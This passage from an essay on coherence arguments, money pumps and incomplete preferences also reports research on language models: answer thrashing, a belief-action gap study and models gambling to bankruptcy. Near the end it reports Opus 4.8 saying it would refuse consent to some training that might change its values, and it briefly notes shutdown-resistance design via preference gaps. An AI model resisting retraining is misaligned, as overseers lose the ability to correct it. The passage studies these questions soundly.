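Subjects saw the present values, not the dated amounts, so the experiment shows more about how people balance competing interests than about how they think about time. However, other sessions in which coloured tokens stood for periods gave similar results. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, note the further limit that no subject made a choice, waited for a period to pass and then chose again. The experiment therefore found violations of stationarity, which Callender distinguished from changing one's mind, but did not observe subjects changing their minds.

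### A bargain that lasts

Millner and Heal make the same distinction about the theorem, which assumes that the group weighs its members the same way in every period. A defender of coherence arguments can use this to object that a well-run mind would bargain once to settle how much each motive counts, then act as one agent with a fixed utility function.

The objection is correct if the bargain fixes the weights that the mind put on dates at the start: 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.427 and so on. The mind has to keep these weights to avoid the reversals, which come from giving the two motives equal influence in every period. Millner and Heal show that, to keep the weights fixed, each motive's influence on later decisions must change each period in proportion to its discount factor.

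| Period in which the mind decides | Patient motive's influence | Impatient motive's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

In period 1, the mind now values the next period at 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76, so it waits for the 13.5 units as planned. One utility function over dated outcomes describes everything it does, and no trader can make it swap back. It satisfies the coherence argument without either motive overriding the other. The impatient motive loses influence over later periods, but in period 0 it discounted those periods heavily.

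By period 5 that motive has almost no influence and may favor reopening the bargain. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them half each. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share. A planner who treated every date alike would take some of Bertha's savings so that the remaining money was again split equally. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from her share.

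They also cite a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, in which a consistent bargain with shifting weights fits the data much better than a single discount factor for the whole household. But members of a household can remember a bargain and hold each other to it. A bargain is even easier for the twins, since each can take her half and leave. Motives in one mind, however, share whatever the person consumes, and a purely forward-looking impatient motive is not affected by past pleasures.

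A simple deal shows the value of enforcement. The mind is again due 10 units in period 1. It could instead have 4.5 units now and 6 in period 2, but in period 1 it would be able to trade the 6 units for 4.5 immediately.

| Outcome | Value in period 0 to the impatient motive | Value in period 0 to the patient motive |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 10 in period 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Deal kept: 4.5 now, 6 in period 2 | 6 | 9.36 |
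| Deal broken: 4.5 now, 4.5 in period 1 | 6.75 | 8.55 |

Both motives prefer a lasting deal to no deal. But if they have equal influence again in period 1, the 6 units are worth only 6 × 0.70 = 4.2, so the mind exchanges them for 4.5. The patient motive then ends up worse off than without the deal. If both motives must agree to the deal and both foresee this, they won't make it, and each gets less than it would have from a lasting deal.

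A lock on the 6 units would solve the problem, and both motives would gain from giving up anything up to 0.36 units now to get one. Thaler and Shefrin's planner has the authority to impose such a lock where one exists. Ainslie's personal rules may have the same effect without a lock, if similar deals will come up again and breaking this one would put the later ones at risk. But such a rule works only while the person expects to keep following it.

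The prospect of a joint loss therefore gives conflicting motives a reason to become one consistent agent, as Omohundro's account of self-repair would suggest, but it doesn't give them the means. As with the present-biased planner who rewrites itself, which agent they become depends on when they first manage it. A veto for each motive over changes of plan could also protect the deal, without a fixed set of weights. The patient motive would block the early payout in period 1, because it values the 6 units at 5.4 and the payout at only 4.5.

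## A mind whose motives each hold a veto

The veto that would have protected the two motives' deal could also apply to every other choice a mind makes, so that the mind would change course only when all its motives agreed. The researcher John Wentworth once argued that nobody can exploit such an agent, even though no utility function describes it. He now thinks the agent misses out on gains it could have had, and explains why in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. Their example is the two of them sharing a pizza.

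### Two people and one pizza

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David stand for two motives in one mind. They share one pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to mushroom. The same vetoes block swaps between anchovy and pepperoni. So the pizza they end up with depends on the one they already have.

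The pair's preferences are incomplete. It has a gap between anchovy and mushroom, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, a small improvement to either pizza would settle the choice. Replacing mushroom with pepperoni is an improvement for both John and David, yet the pair still won't trade anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy.

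This rules out a utility function over toppings. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utilities, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

A trader still can't pump money from the pair. John and David accept a swap only if it leaves both of them better off after any fee, so no series of swaps can return them to the same pizza with less money. The same rule would have protected the mind that averaged its patient and impatient motives and paid to swap back and forth. The impatient motive would have vetoed the first swap, because in period 0 the 10 units it would give up were worth 5 to it, and the later 13.5 units only about 3.4.

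Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets, which are hard to exploit but don't seem to maximize any one utility function. Each trader in a market accepts only trades that suit them, much as John and David do. Wentworth argued that if an agent has incomplete preferences and nobody can exploit it, it can be modelled as a committee of this kind.

### A loss that nothing forces

An agent can't decide by keeping what it has when it has nothing yet. An agent with gaps in its preferences might instead pick either option whenever it has no preference between them, but this exposes it to a simple money pump suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang. In this example, A is the pepperoni pizza, A-minus is the slightly worse mushroom pizza, and B is the anchovy pizza.

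1. The agent has A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A-minus in exchange for B. The agent has no preference between these either, so it may accept again.

The agent now has mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni, and this can happen even if it knew about both offers from the start. But it could have refused either offer without acting against any preference, unlike the academic whose preferences required a payment to the dean. If the agent tosses a coin each time, it ends up with mushroom one time in four. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls pumps like this non-forcing and considers them poor schemes for an exploiter, who may end up having only swapped anchovy for pepperoni.

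Thornley, who pointed out that the theorems behind coherence arguments contain nothing about losses, describes a policy that removes even the chance of a loss. The agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. It won't take mushroom after giving up pepperoni, so it ends up with either pepperoni or anchovy.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between X and Y.

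1. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it rules out X when the agent prefers X to Y.
2. It rules out X only if X is worse than A.
3. Y is worse than X, and X is worse than A, so Y is worse than A too.
4. Turning down A could therefore lead only to something worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

The third step requires strict preference to be transitive. The fourth requires the agent to know which trades are coming and reason backwards from them. Suppose instead that the agent gives up pepperoni expecting a choice that includes anchovy, but the trader then offers only mushroom or cheese. Both are worse than pepperoni, so the policy forbids both and the agent can't follow it. Thornley replies that a loss like this comes from the agent's ignorance and doesn't show that its preferences are flawed.

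### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson thinks that options the agent can no longer have shouldn't affect its choice. Once it has given up the pepperoni, only mushroom and anchovy are left, and it has no preference between those, so taking the mushroom isn't irrational. The mistake was to give up the pepperoni, since this could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to it.

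Caution stops Chang's pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that exploits it. Suppose that a dollar or two isn't enough to settle the choice between pepperoni and anchovy. A trader makes the following offers to an agent with a pepperoni pizza, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the pepperoni.
2. Pay $2 and keep the pepperoni.
3. Swap it for anchovy, free of charge.
4. Swap it for anchovy and pay $1.

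The agent can keep the pepperoni for nothing by refusing all four. But a cautious agent reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer it has no preference between keeping the pepperoni and paying $1 for anchovy, so it might do either.
- At the third offer, refusing might therefore lead it to pay $1 for anchovy, which is worse than getting anchovy free. Refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to the free anchovy, so it would accept.
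- At the second offer, the choice is between paying $2 for pepperoni and getting anchovy free. It might do either.
- At the first offer, refusing might therefore lead it to pay $2 for pepperoni, and can't lead to anything it prefers to paying $1. So it pays $1.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused free anchovy won't pay $1 for anchovy, and an agent that has refused to pay $1 for pepperoni won't pay $2 for it. If it knows this about itself, it can safely refuse the first offer, and it will end up with pepperoni or anchovy at no cost.

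Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required a similar rule, to stick to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He doubts that rationality requires this. The agent's reason not to plan on paying for anchovy was that it could have anchovy free. By the fourth offer, free anchovy is no longer available, so the agent no longer has that reason.

That may be correct as an account of rationality, but a forecast about capable agents doesn't depend on it. If an agent can follow Thornley's policy without acting against its preferences, and avoids losses by doing so, we have no reason to expect it to fill the gaps in its preferences instead. Gustafsson's pump does show that an agent with gaps can't rely on its preferences alone to avoid losses, and must also use its own history to break ties.

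Other philosophers don't regard gaps as a defect. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposes a rule for choosing without them. Philosophers often use small improvements, like the one from mushroom to pepperoni, to show that someone's preferences have gaps. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that these cases need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

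### A contract between the motives

Wentworth and Lorell argue that gaps in an agent's preferences hurt it even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose John and David start with a cheese pizza and get three chances to swap, each time for a randomly chosen topping. John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up these vetoes, they would sometimes go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

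So before the offers start, they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. The pair now ranks the toppings in a single order: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If all five toppings are equally likely each time, the chances of ending up with each pizza are as follows.

| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract | With a randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
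| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Here both gain on average from the simple contract, but with different odds one might lose. For example, David would give up too much anchovy if swaps from anchovy to pepperoni came up much more often than swaps from mushroom to anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a random draw at the signing to decide whether each concession takes effect. In this case John's always takes effect, and David's does with a probability of 7/9. The chance of anchovy then stays the same, and 4.8 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to pepperoni.

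Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps like these are unstable. As long as a gap remains, another contract can benefit the motives, and the contracting will stop only when a utility function describes the whole agent. This matters for AI because Thornley has proposed using gaps to design systems that do not resist being shut down. A system that filled in its own gaps might lose that property.

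The gain isn't guaranteed, though. If John and David start with mushroom instead of cheese, no version of this contract benefits them both. With their vetoes in place, they would never have anchovy, so John's concession introduces a pizza he dislikes without making pepperoni more likely. Wentworth and Lorell note that John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and that the contract may have to change as they learn more.

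John and David must also be able to enforce their deal. Once John has let them swap mushroom for anchovy, David has his favourite of the three disputed toppings and would do better to veto pepperoni after all. If David is free to do that, John has no reason to sign. A lasting deal between the patient and impatient motives faced the same difficulty.

A direct reply, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies that gaps in preferences lead to dominated strategies. Its rule, which builds on Bradley's, applies to whole plans instead of single trades. The agent considers the plans it finds acceptable now and avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. The reply proves that this rule protects naive, sophisticated and resolute agents from forced and unforced losses. When events are uncertain, the proof for naive agents requires that an event's probability doesn't depend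 on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

This result is compatible with the arithmetic of the contract. John and David do badly because they judge each swap separately. If they compared whole plans at the start, they would see that they both prefer the contract to keeping their vetoes. An agent can therefore avoid doing badly in this way, while still having gaps, if it doesn't veto trade by trade.

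It is less clear how much the gaps matter once the agent has chosen a plan. In the reply's example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It sets off towards one of them arbitrarily, and from then on we can predict where it will end up. If it goes to the hay, this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water, since it might choose water the next time. But an agent that planned its whole future at the start would soon behave as if it had complete preferences, even if nobody could have predicted which ones. If an agent instead meets choices it had never considered, some gaps always remain, however many choices it faces, according to a proof in the reply.

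### When the preference changes or the urge takes over

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same from one offer to the next, but the present-biased agent's preferences change. Once it has given up its 60 units for a later 100, Thornley's policy forbids it to pay to swap back, because it would end up with less than the 60 it gave up. But on day 10, it prefers to swap back.

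The policy therefore requires much more of this agent than of one with gaps in its preferences. John and David would only need to remember what they had turned down and use it to break a tie. The present-biased agent would have to overrule a strict preference. If it could do that, it would do as well as the resolute agent, but adopting the policy won't help it if it knows that it can't.

Compulsive agents may not be able to use the policy. A drinker in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode doesn't consider what they turned down earlier, and wouldn't act on it if they did. Goldstein's heroin user might have remembered such a policy, but he seems to have lacked the power to follow it. Ainslie's personal rules may give a person some of that power, but only while the person expects to keep the rules.

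A veto has the same weakness. Neither John nor David can get a new pizza without the other's consent, but a craving can send someone out to buy cigarettes even when their other motives weigh against it. When vetoes do work, they preserve bad habits as well as good ones. If a craving and a wish to be healthy could each block any change, a smoker would never quit, just as a non-smoker would never start.

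### One decision or many

Someone who can't follow a rule against an urge may still be able to reduce how often they have to follow it. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps work only on agents that decide about each offer separately. An agent that decided about all the offers together would see that refusing them all was better than paying to end up where it started. This would protect it even if its preferences were cyclic, provided that it could compare these outcomes and wanted to be better off.

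On this view, consistent preferences are a safeguard for agents that make decisions one at a time. Deciding everything at once is another, but it can be difficult and demanding over long periods, partly because a person's self-control may not extend far enough into the future.

Foresight is less reliable than either. Gustafsson's academic escaped the dean's original scheme by stopping after the first trade. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes an exploiter who prevents this by repeating any offer the agent refuses. Suppose the dean meets the academic three times and each time offers the next contract in the cycle for $20.

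| Trades accepted | What the academic ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | Contract A |
| One | Contract C, less $20 |
| Two | Contract B, less $40 |
| Three | Contract A, less $60 |

The academic prefers each of the last three outcomes to the one above it, so at the third meeting they would accept, whatever they had done before. Knowing this, they would also accept at the second meeting, because one more trade is always an improvement. At the first meeting, refusing would therefore lead to two trades and accepting to three, so the academic accepts and ends up paying $60 to get contract A back. Rabinowicz notes that a resolute academic would avoid this, but he doesn't think rationality requires being resolute, because rationality applies to each act separately.

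The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that someone who can't control their later choices never has the option of refusing every offer, so they haven't chosen anything dominated. Hedden defended the Russian nobleman similarly. Levi compared the fees to a tax on having certain preferences, and saw no general reason to change one's preferences to avoid it. Rabinowicz replied that some agents could decide on the whole sequence but don't, and that they do have the option of refusing every offer. He agreed, though, that avoiding the tax isn't always worthwhile.

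Bernheim and Rangel's drinker can enter a clinic, which replaces the evening's later decisions with a single one but also spoils the evening. With the numbers used earlier, entering the clinic is better than staying at home only if a night's drinking does more than 29 units of harm. Below that, the drinker does better to stay out of the clinic and accept that they will sometimes drink.

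## Language models that act against their own judgement

Goldstein's heroin user went looking for the drug while thinking that this would be disastrous. Some language models have shown what looks like similar behavior in their written output, where they couldn't stop producing a wrong number.

### A wrong answer that keeps coming back

During training, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly calculated 24 cm² but wrote 48. It identified the mistake, wrote 48 again, and added, "I keep writing 48 by accident." After more failed corrections, it suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

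Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published excerpts in February 2026 in the model's system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic calls the behaviour "answer thrashing". Training rewarded the model when its answer matched a stored one, and thrashing often occurred on problems where the stored answer was wrong. The stored answer for the triangle was 48, so training rewarded that number, while the model's general skill at algebra still led to the correct answer, 24.

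Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They traced the answer to a feature, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write "48". This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had done any working. For the same passage, a tool that puts activations into words produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

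A feature that Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. Anthropic saw no thrashing in ordinary trial use.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that thrashing occurred in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

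Anthropic also revised its explanation, because Mythos Preview thrashed over things other than wrongly marked answers, such as variable names in code. It now thinks any memorized sequence may cause thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reproduces two examples. In one, the model keeps writing 81.0 milliwatts while saying the answer is 405 or 810. In the other, it tries to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault".

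On average over 40 cases, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong thing, stayed high during the struggle, and returned to normal once it recovered. Representations of calm and contentment fell, stayed low, and returned to normal at the same points.

### A drive, a fault or an imitation

Thrashing might be a fault in decoding, the step that turns a network's output into text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate procedure picks one, usually with some randomness. If 24 had a 95% chance, an unlucky pick could still produce 48. But six independent picks would all miss 24 only about once in 64 million attempts. The picks aren't quite independent, because language models tend to repeat what is already in the text, so each 48 may make the next one more likely. That could prolong thrashing, but it doesn't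 explain the feature that was active before the first 48.

Imitation of human writing probably explains much of the language. People who can't stop making a mistake write things like "AAGGH", and the model learned from what people write. The emotion measurements don't rule this out, since they may partly reflect the meaning of the words. However, imitation doesn't explain why the number was 48.

The best explanation is that the model has learned both to write what its working supports and to write a particular sequence in a particular place, and here the two conflict. "Drive" may be too strong a word for the second, since nothing suggests that the model would take steps to bring about a 48, as an addict would to find a drug. It is more like the habit of writing last year's date in January. But people usually get the date right once they pay attention, whereas thrashing continues even though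 the model's text is almost entirely about the error. Thrashing therefore fits the definition of a compulsive drive, provided that the working and the attempted corrections express the model's own evaluation.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one copy described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". This describes akrasia well, but the model was interpreting Anthropic's account of the behaviour, not remembering an episode from its training.

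### Indecision in later models

Later Claude models have shown behaviour that looks like thrashing but works differently. In a transcript from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model keeps announcing a final decision about which addresses some code should treat as local, then reopening the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model changing its mind 30 times on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, before committing to one.

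In these cases the model has no settled judgement to act against. It is more like an agent with incomplete preferences, but it doesn't follow the pizza-sharers' rule of keeping what they have, so it loses time with every switch.

Anthropic counts ten or more reversals of an answer as sustained uncertainty. More than 10% of transcripts from early in Opus 4.8's training showed it, while the rate for Opus 5 never exceeded 4%. Opus 4.8's rate fell during training even though nothing penalized the model for expressing doubt, so Anthropic believes the uncertainty itself fell.

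These figures don't show whether thrashing has become rarer, because a count of reversals could include both thrashing and indecision. Anthropic reports that expressions of distress late in training were slightly less common in the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 than in other recent models.

### When a conflict counts as akrasia

To call thrashing akrasia is to claim more than that a model produced two conflicting pieces of text. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, defines an agent as epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. This definition doesn't directly cover actions such as writing a wrong answer or placing a bet, but Agolli's argument helps show what evidence we would need to call them akratic.

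Suppose an AI agent examines some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to an error. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes its conclusion.

An obvious remedy is a veto, which makes the agent drop any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Defenders of the veto can admit that the self-assessment is sometimes wrong. If it is usually right, and the agent can't tell when it is wrong, always deferring to it will work better than never deferring.

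Agolli replies that an artificial agent may be able to tell the difference even if its self-assessment doesn't reflect it. A network may contain information that has no effect on its conclusions. Other information may affect which conclusions it keeps but not its judgements about whether they are justified. The process that keeps conclusions could then respond to signs of good reasoning that the self-assessment can't use.

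For example, suppose an agent's self-assessment rejects 100 conclusions, of which 80 are mistaken and 20 are sound. Without a veto, the agent drops 75 of the mistaken conclusions and 5 of the sound ones. It keeps the other 20, of which 15 are sound. A veto would change the outcome only for those 20, and 75% of those changes would be errors, even though 80% of the self-assessment's rejections are correct. So when this agent keeps a belief it judges unjustified, that is usually a sign of competence.

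Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment should be able to prompt further checks, or delay an action, without automatically settling what the agent believes. A conflict between a model's conclusions and its assessments doesn't show which is wrong, so training the model to make them agree may damage whichever was right. In the triangle example, the working was right and the answer, 48, was wrong, so a developer who rewarded only agreement between them might end up with a model that argues for the wrong answer.

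For actions, these distinctions suggest asking four things:

- Does anything other than the act itself show that the model judges the act to be worse?
- Can that judgement influence what the model does, or is it only something researchers can decode?
- Do the judgement and the act belong to the same agent? Agolli raises this question about conflicting beliefs too.
- Could the model have acted otherwise? A person with a tic may dislike what they do, but philosophers wouldn't usually call it akrasia.

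Thrashing does well on the first two questions. The model's working and corrections show a judgement, which usually prevails in Mythos Preview. The same network writes both the mistake and the correction in a single passage, so it is reasonable to speak of one agent. The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because a model that repeatedly tries and fails to write 24 may be more like someone with a tic than someone with a weak will.

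### Walking into a wall

The second question is whether a judgement affects what a model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a task where they knew the best move at every step. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose internals anyone can inspect, a text map of a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it was shown the whole map but none of its earlier moves, wrote out its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. If it moved into a wall, it stayed where it was. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

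They used probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a fact from a network's activations, to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They estimated its preferences from its moves, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method calculates a value for each position from the activations and assumes that the model is more likely to make moves that lead to higher values. It then adjusts the values to fit the moves the model actually made.

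Combining the two shows how much worse a move is than the best one available, by the agent's own estimated values. Suppose the probes imply an 80% chance that the model takes itself to be in cell A and a 20% chance that it takes itself to be in cell B. Going left is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, while going up is worth 0 from A and 2 from B.

- An agent that knew its cell would get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average.
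- Going left, the best single move given this belief, is worth 0.8.
- Going up is worth 0.4.

If the model goes up, it falls 0.8 short of the informed agent. Half of that shortfall comes from lacking information about which cell it is in. Okcu and colleagues call the other half, the difference between going left and going up, the belief-action gap.

They measured both parts twice, once when they forced the model to move without any reasoning, and once after it had reasoned.

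| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Part due to uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

The gap therefore accounted for 69% of the shortfall without reasoning and 46% after it. These are shares of an average loss, not the proportion of bad moves that the gap caused, and Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. The shares were lower for positions that were not in the probes' training data, at 45% without reasoning and 30% after it.

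The table would not show a bad preference, because the values are estimated from the model's own moves. If the model valued the wrong cell and moved there, its shortfall would be zero. The estimated values also correctly predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions, so part of the gap may be error in estimating what the model values. The method worked much better when the researchers trained it on a perfect planner's moves, which suggests that the activations contain information about good moves that the model doesn't always use.

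The most striking evidence that the model acted against its own judgement comes from three cases in which it walked into a wall. When asked about the direction it had chosen, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked it. The researchers obtained these reports by running the model separately on the same situations, so the reports show that the model could work out that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so when it moved.

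Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or word fragments). Much of the apparent deliberation therefore came too late to affect the move. But the text did influence the choice. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's forced choice followed it. Direct edits to the activations had much less influence on the move, even though probes could read the state from them.

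Nothing in these results points to a second motive. No rival goal makes walking into a wall attractive, and human writing is not an obvious source of the behaviour. The gap also narrows when the model has a chance to reason, which suggests that it fails to use information in time. That failure is a fault in decoding only if "decoding" covers everything between a belief and a move. Bernheim and Rangel's drinker also acts without using available knowledge, but a cue makes the drinker pursue a drink in particular.

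### Letting a model choose its stake

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine designed to lose them money. Most of the models were small, and all were released in 2024 or 2025. The researchers use "addiction-like" only for behaviour that matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses, and don't claim that the models feel any craving.

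Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the model lost 10% of its stake on an average bet. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. The researchers combined these rules with 32 versions of the instructions, some of which asked the model to set its own target.

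Depending on the model, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and 5 to 72% of games when they chose their own bets. After one loss, models that chose their own bets increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58%. This share also rose with fixed bets, because the balance had shrunk, but only by 10%.

In a second task, the models chose in each round between leaving safely and taking one of three losing gambles. The riskiest and safest gambles had the same expected loss. Asking models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and made them choose the riskiest gamble more often. Models raised their target during play in almost half of these games, compared with 11 to 17% of games without that instruction. Telling them to maximize their reward had no clear effect on the bankruptcy rate.

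The models might have gone bankrupt more often simply because they could place larger bets. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same maximum bet under both rules. One rule made the model bet the maximum every time, and the other let it bet any amount up to that maximum. Choosing the amount still raised the average bankruptcy rate, by 7.3 to 45.3 percentage points depending on the maximum.

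A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model that had gone bankrupt most often, added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Bet $70 every round | 2% |
| Choose a bet of up to $70 once and keep it | 5% |
| Choose a bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Choose any bet up to the whole balance every round | 80% |

The model's behaviour depended on whether it could choose again after a loss. When the bet was fixed, the model usually stopped after its first loss. This may partly be because losing $70 leaves too little for another $70 bet. But in the experiment with equal maximums, the difference also appeared when the maximum was $10, where that explanation doesn't apply.

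Lee and colleagues also tested for imitation by adding to the instructions an example game in which a player kept raising the stakes. The example increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, and they conclude that imitation explains little of the effect. This is good evidence against copying from the prompt, but weaker evidence against imitation of training text. That text includes many descriptions of gamblers chasing their losses, which a model could imitate without an example in the prompt.

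The researchers could inspect the internals of two models, LLaMA and Gemma-2-9B. For each, they took the difference between the model's activations when it bet high and when it bet low. Adding this difference to the model's activations changed how much it bet, more clearly in Gemma. A separate set of internal features predicted risky betting but didn't change it. The first result shows that something inside the models influences the size of their bets, so the behaviour isn't just noise in picking words. It doesn't show that this influence opposes a judgement that the bet is a bad idea.

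Large bets alone don't show that a model is acting against its judgement either. Suppose a model wants only to turn its $100 into $300. Betting everything at once succeeds 30% of the time. Betting $10 at a time succeeds only about 8% of the time, because it takes many more bets and each one loses money on average. Betting everything is therefore the better plan for that goal, although it usually ends in bankruptcy. In the riskier conditions, the models' reasoning also contained more talk of patterns and more misjudged odds, and a model that bets because it thinks a win is due isn't acting against its judgement.

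The moving targets are better evidence of inconsistency. A model that plans to stop at $150 and then raises its target to $200 has abandoned its plan, much as a present-biased planner does. But it may approve of the new target when it sets it. To show akrasia, we would need a model that bets while still judging that it should stop. The experiments also suggest that the models were partly confused about their aims, because explicit instructions to maximize expected value reduced the difference between the two betting rules wherever there was one.

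### Whether the failures could recur for profit

A money pump has to leave the agent worse off by its own standards, and a trader who wants a steady income also needs the agent to keep accepting the same trades. The slot machine comes closest to meeting both conditions. When GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70, it bet only $15 to $20 on average but played 17 to 20 rounds. It staked something like $250 to $400 in total, so it could expect to lose $25 to $40 of its original $100. The machine's owner doesn't need to know the model's preferences, as long as the model keeps playing. But the loss isn't certain, and a model that values the chance of a big win might accept it.

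Thrashing would allow a more certain profit if someone could find a reliable trigger. That person could bet with a model about the area of the triangle and collect whenever its final answer was 48. If the model had no memory of earlier conversations, the same bet would work in each new one. But after failing several times in one conversation, the model would have evidence in the transcript that it can't trust its own answer. It could then refuse the next bet, or precommit by having a calculator submit the answer. Thrashing is also rare, and a developer who learns of a trigger can correct the answer key and retrain the model.

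In the grid world, the same loss can keep recurring because the model's input doesn't include its earlier moves. Suppose the model walks into a particular wall 80% of the time. Each failure leaves it in the same place with the same map, so it wastes four moves on average before it moves elsewhere. Anyone who charged it for each move could profit by putting a wall in the right place. Here, giving the model a record of its past moves might stop the loss without changing its preferences.

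A record of its earlier attempts doesn't always help a model stop. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a task in which a tool for running commands returned nothing. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly unusual workarounds, and at one point added the comment "This is getting desperate" to its code. In another case, the model wrote that it was giving up on a proof but kept trying. An operator who charged for computing time would have earned more from each attempt, though neither case involved a trader.

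It is harder to say whether a model would repair such failures, since it doesn't control its own training. In at least two of three interviews, Opus 4.8 said it would not consent to training on tasks known to be broken if this might cause distress or change its values. It also warned that training may have shaped what it says about itself. Its stated objection is consistent with Omohundro's prediction that agents will want to remove their vulnerabilities, but doesn't show that it would act to remove them.

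Researchers could adapt the gambling experiments into a test that doesn't rely on the model's statements. Before play begins, they could let the model choose between setting its bet once, for a small fee, and choosing a new bet every round for free. If the model paid the fee, but chased its losses whenever it had to choose every round, that would be the same kind of evidence as smokers in Mindanao putting their savings at risk to help themselves quit.

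## Language models with more than one preference ordering

Testing whether a model would pay to restrict its own later bets requires a series of linked choices, but most research on models' preferences uses isolated ones. Researchers show a model two outcomes, ask which it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether one utility function accounts for the answers. Studies disagree on whether it does, partly because they test for different kinds of consistency.

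### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes by replying only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first, and then calculated the percentage of times each model chose one outcome over the other.

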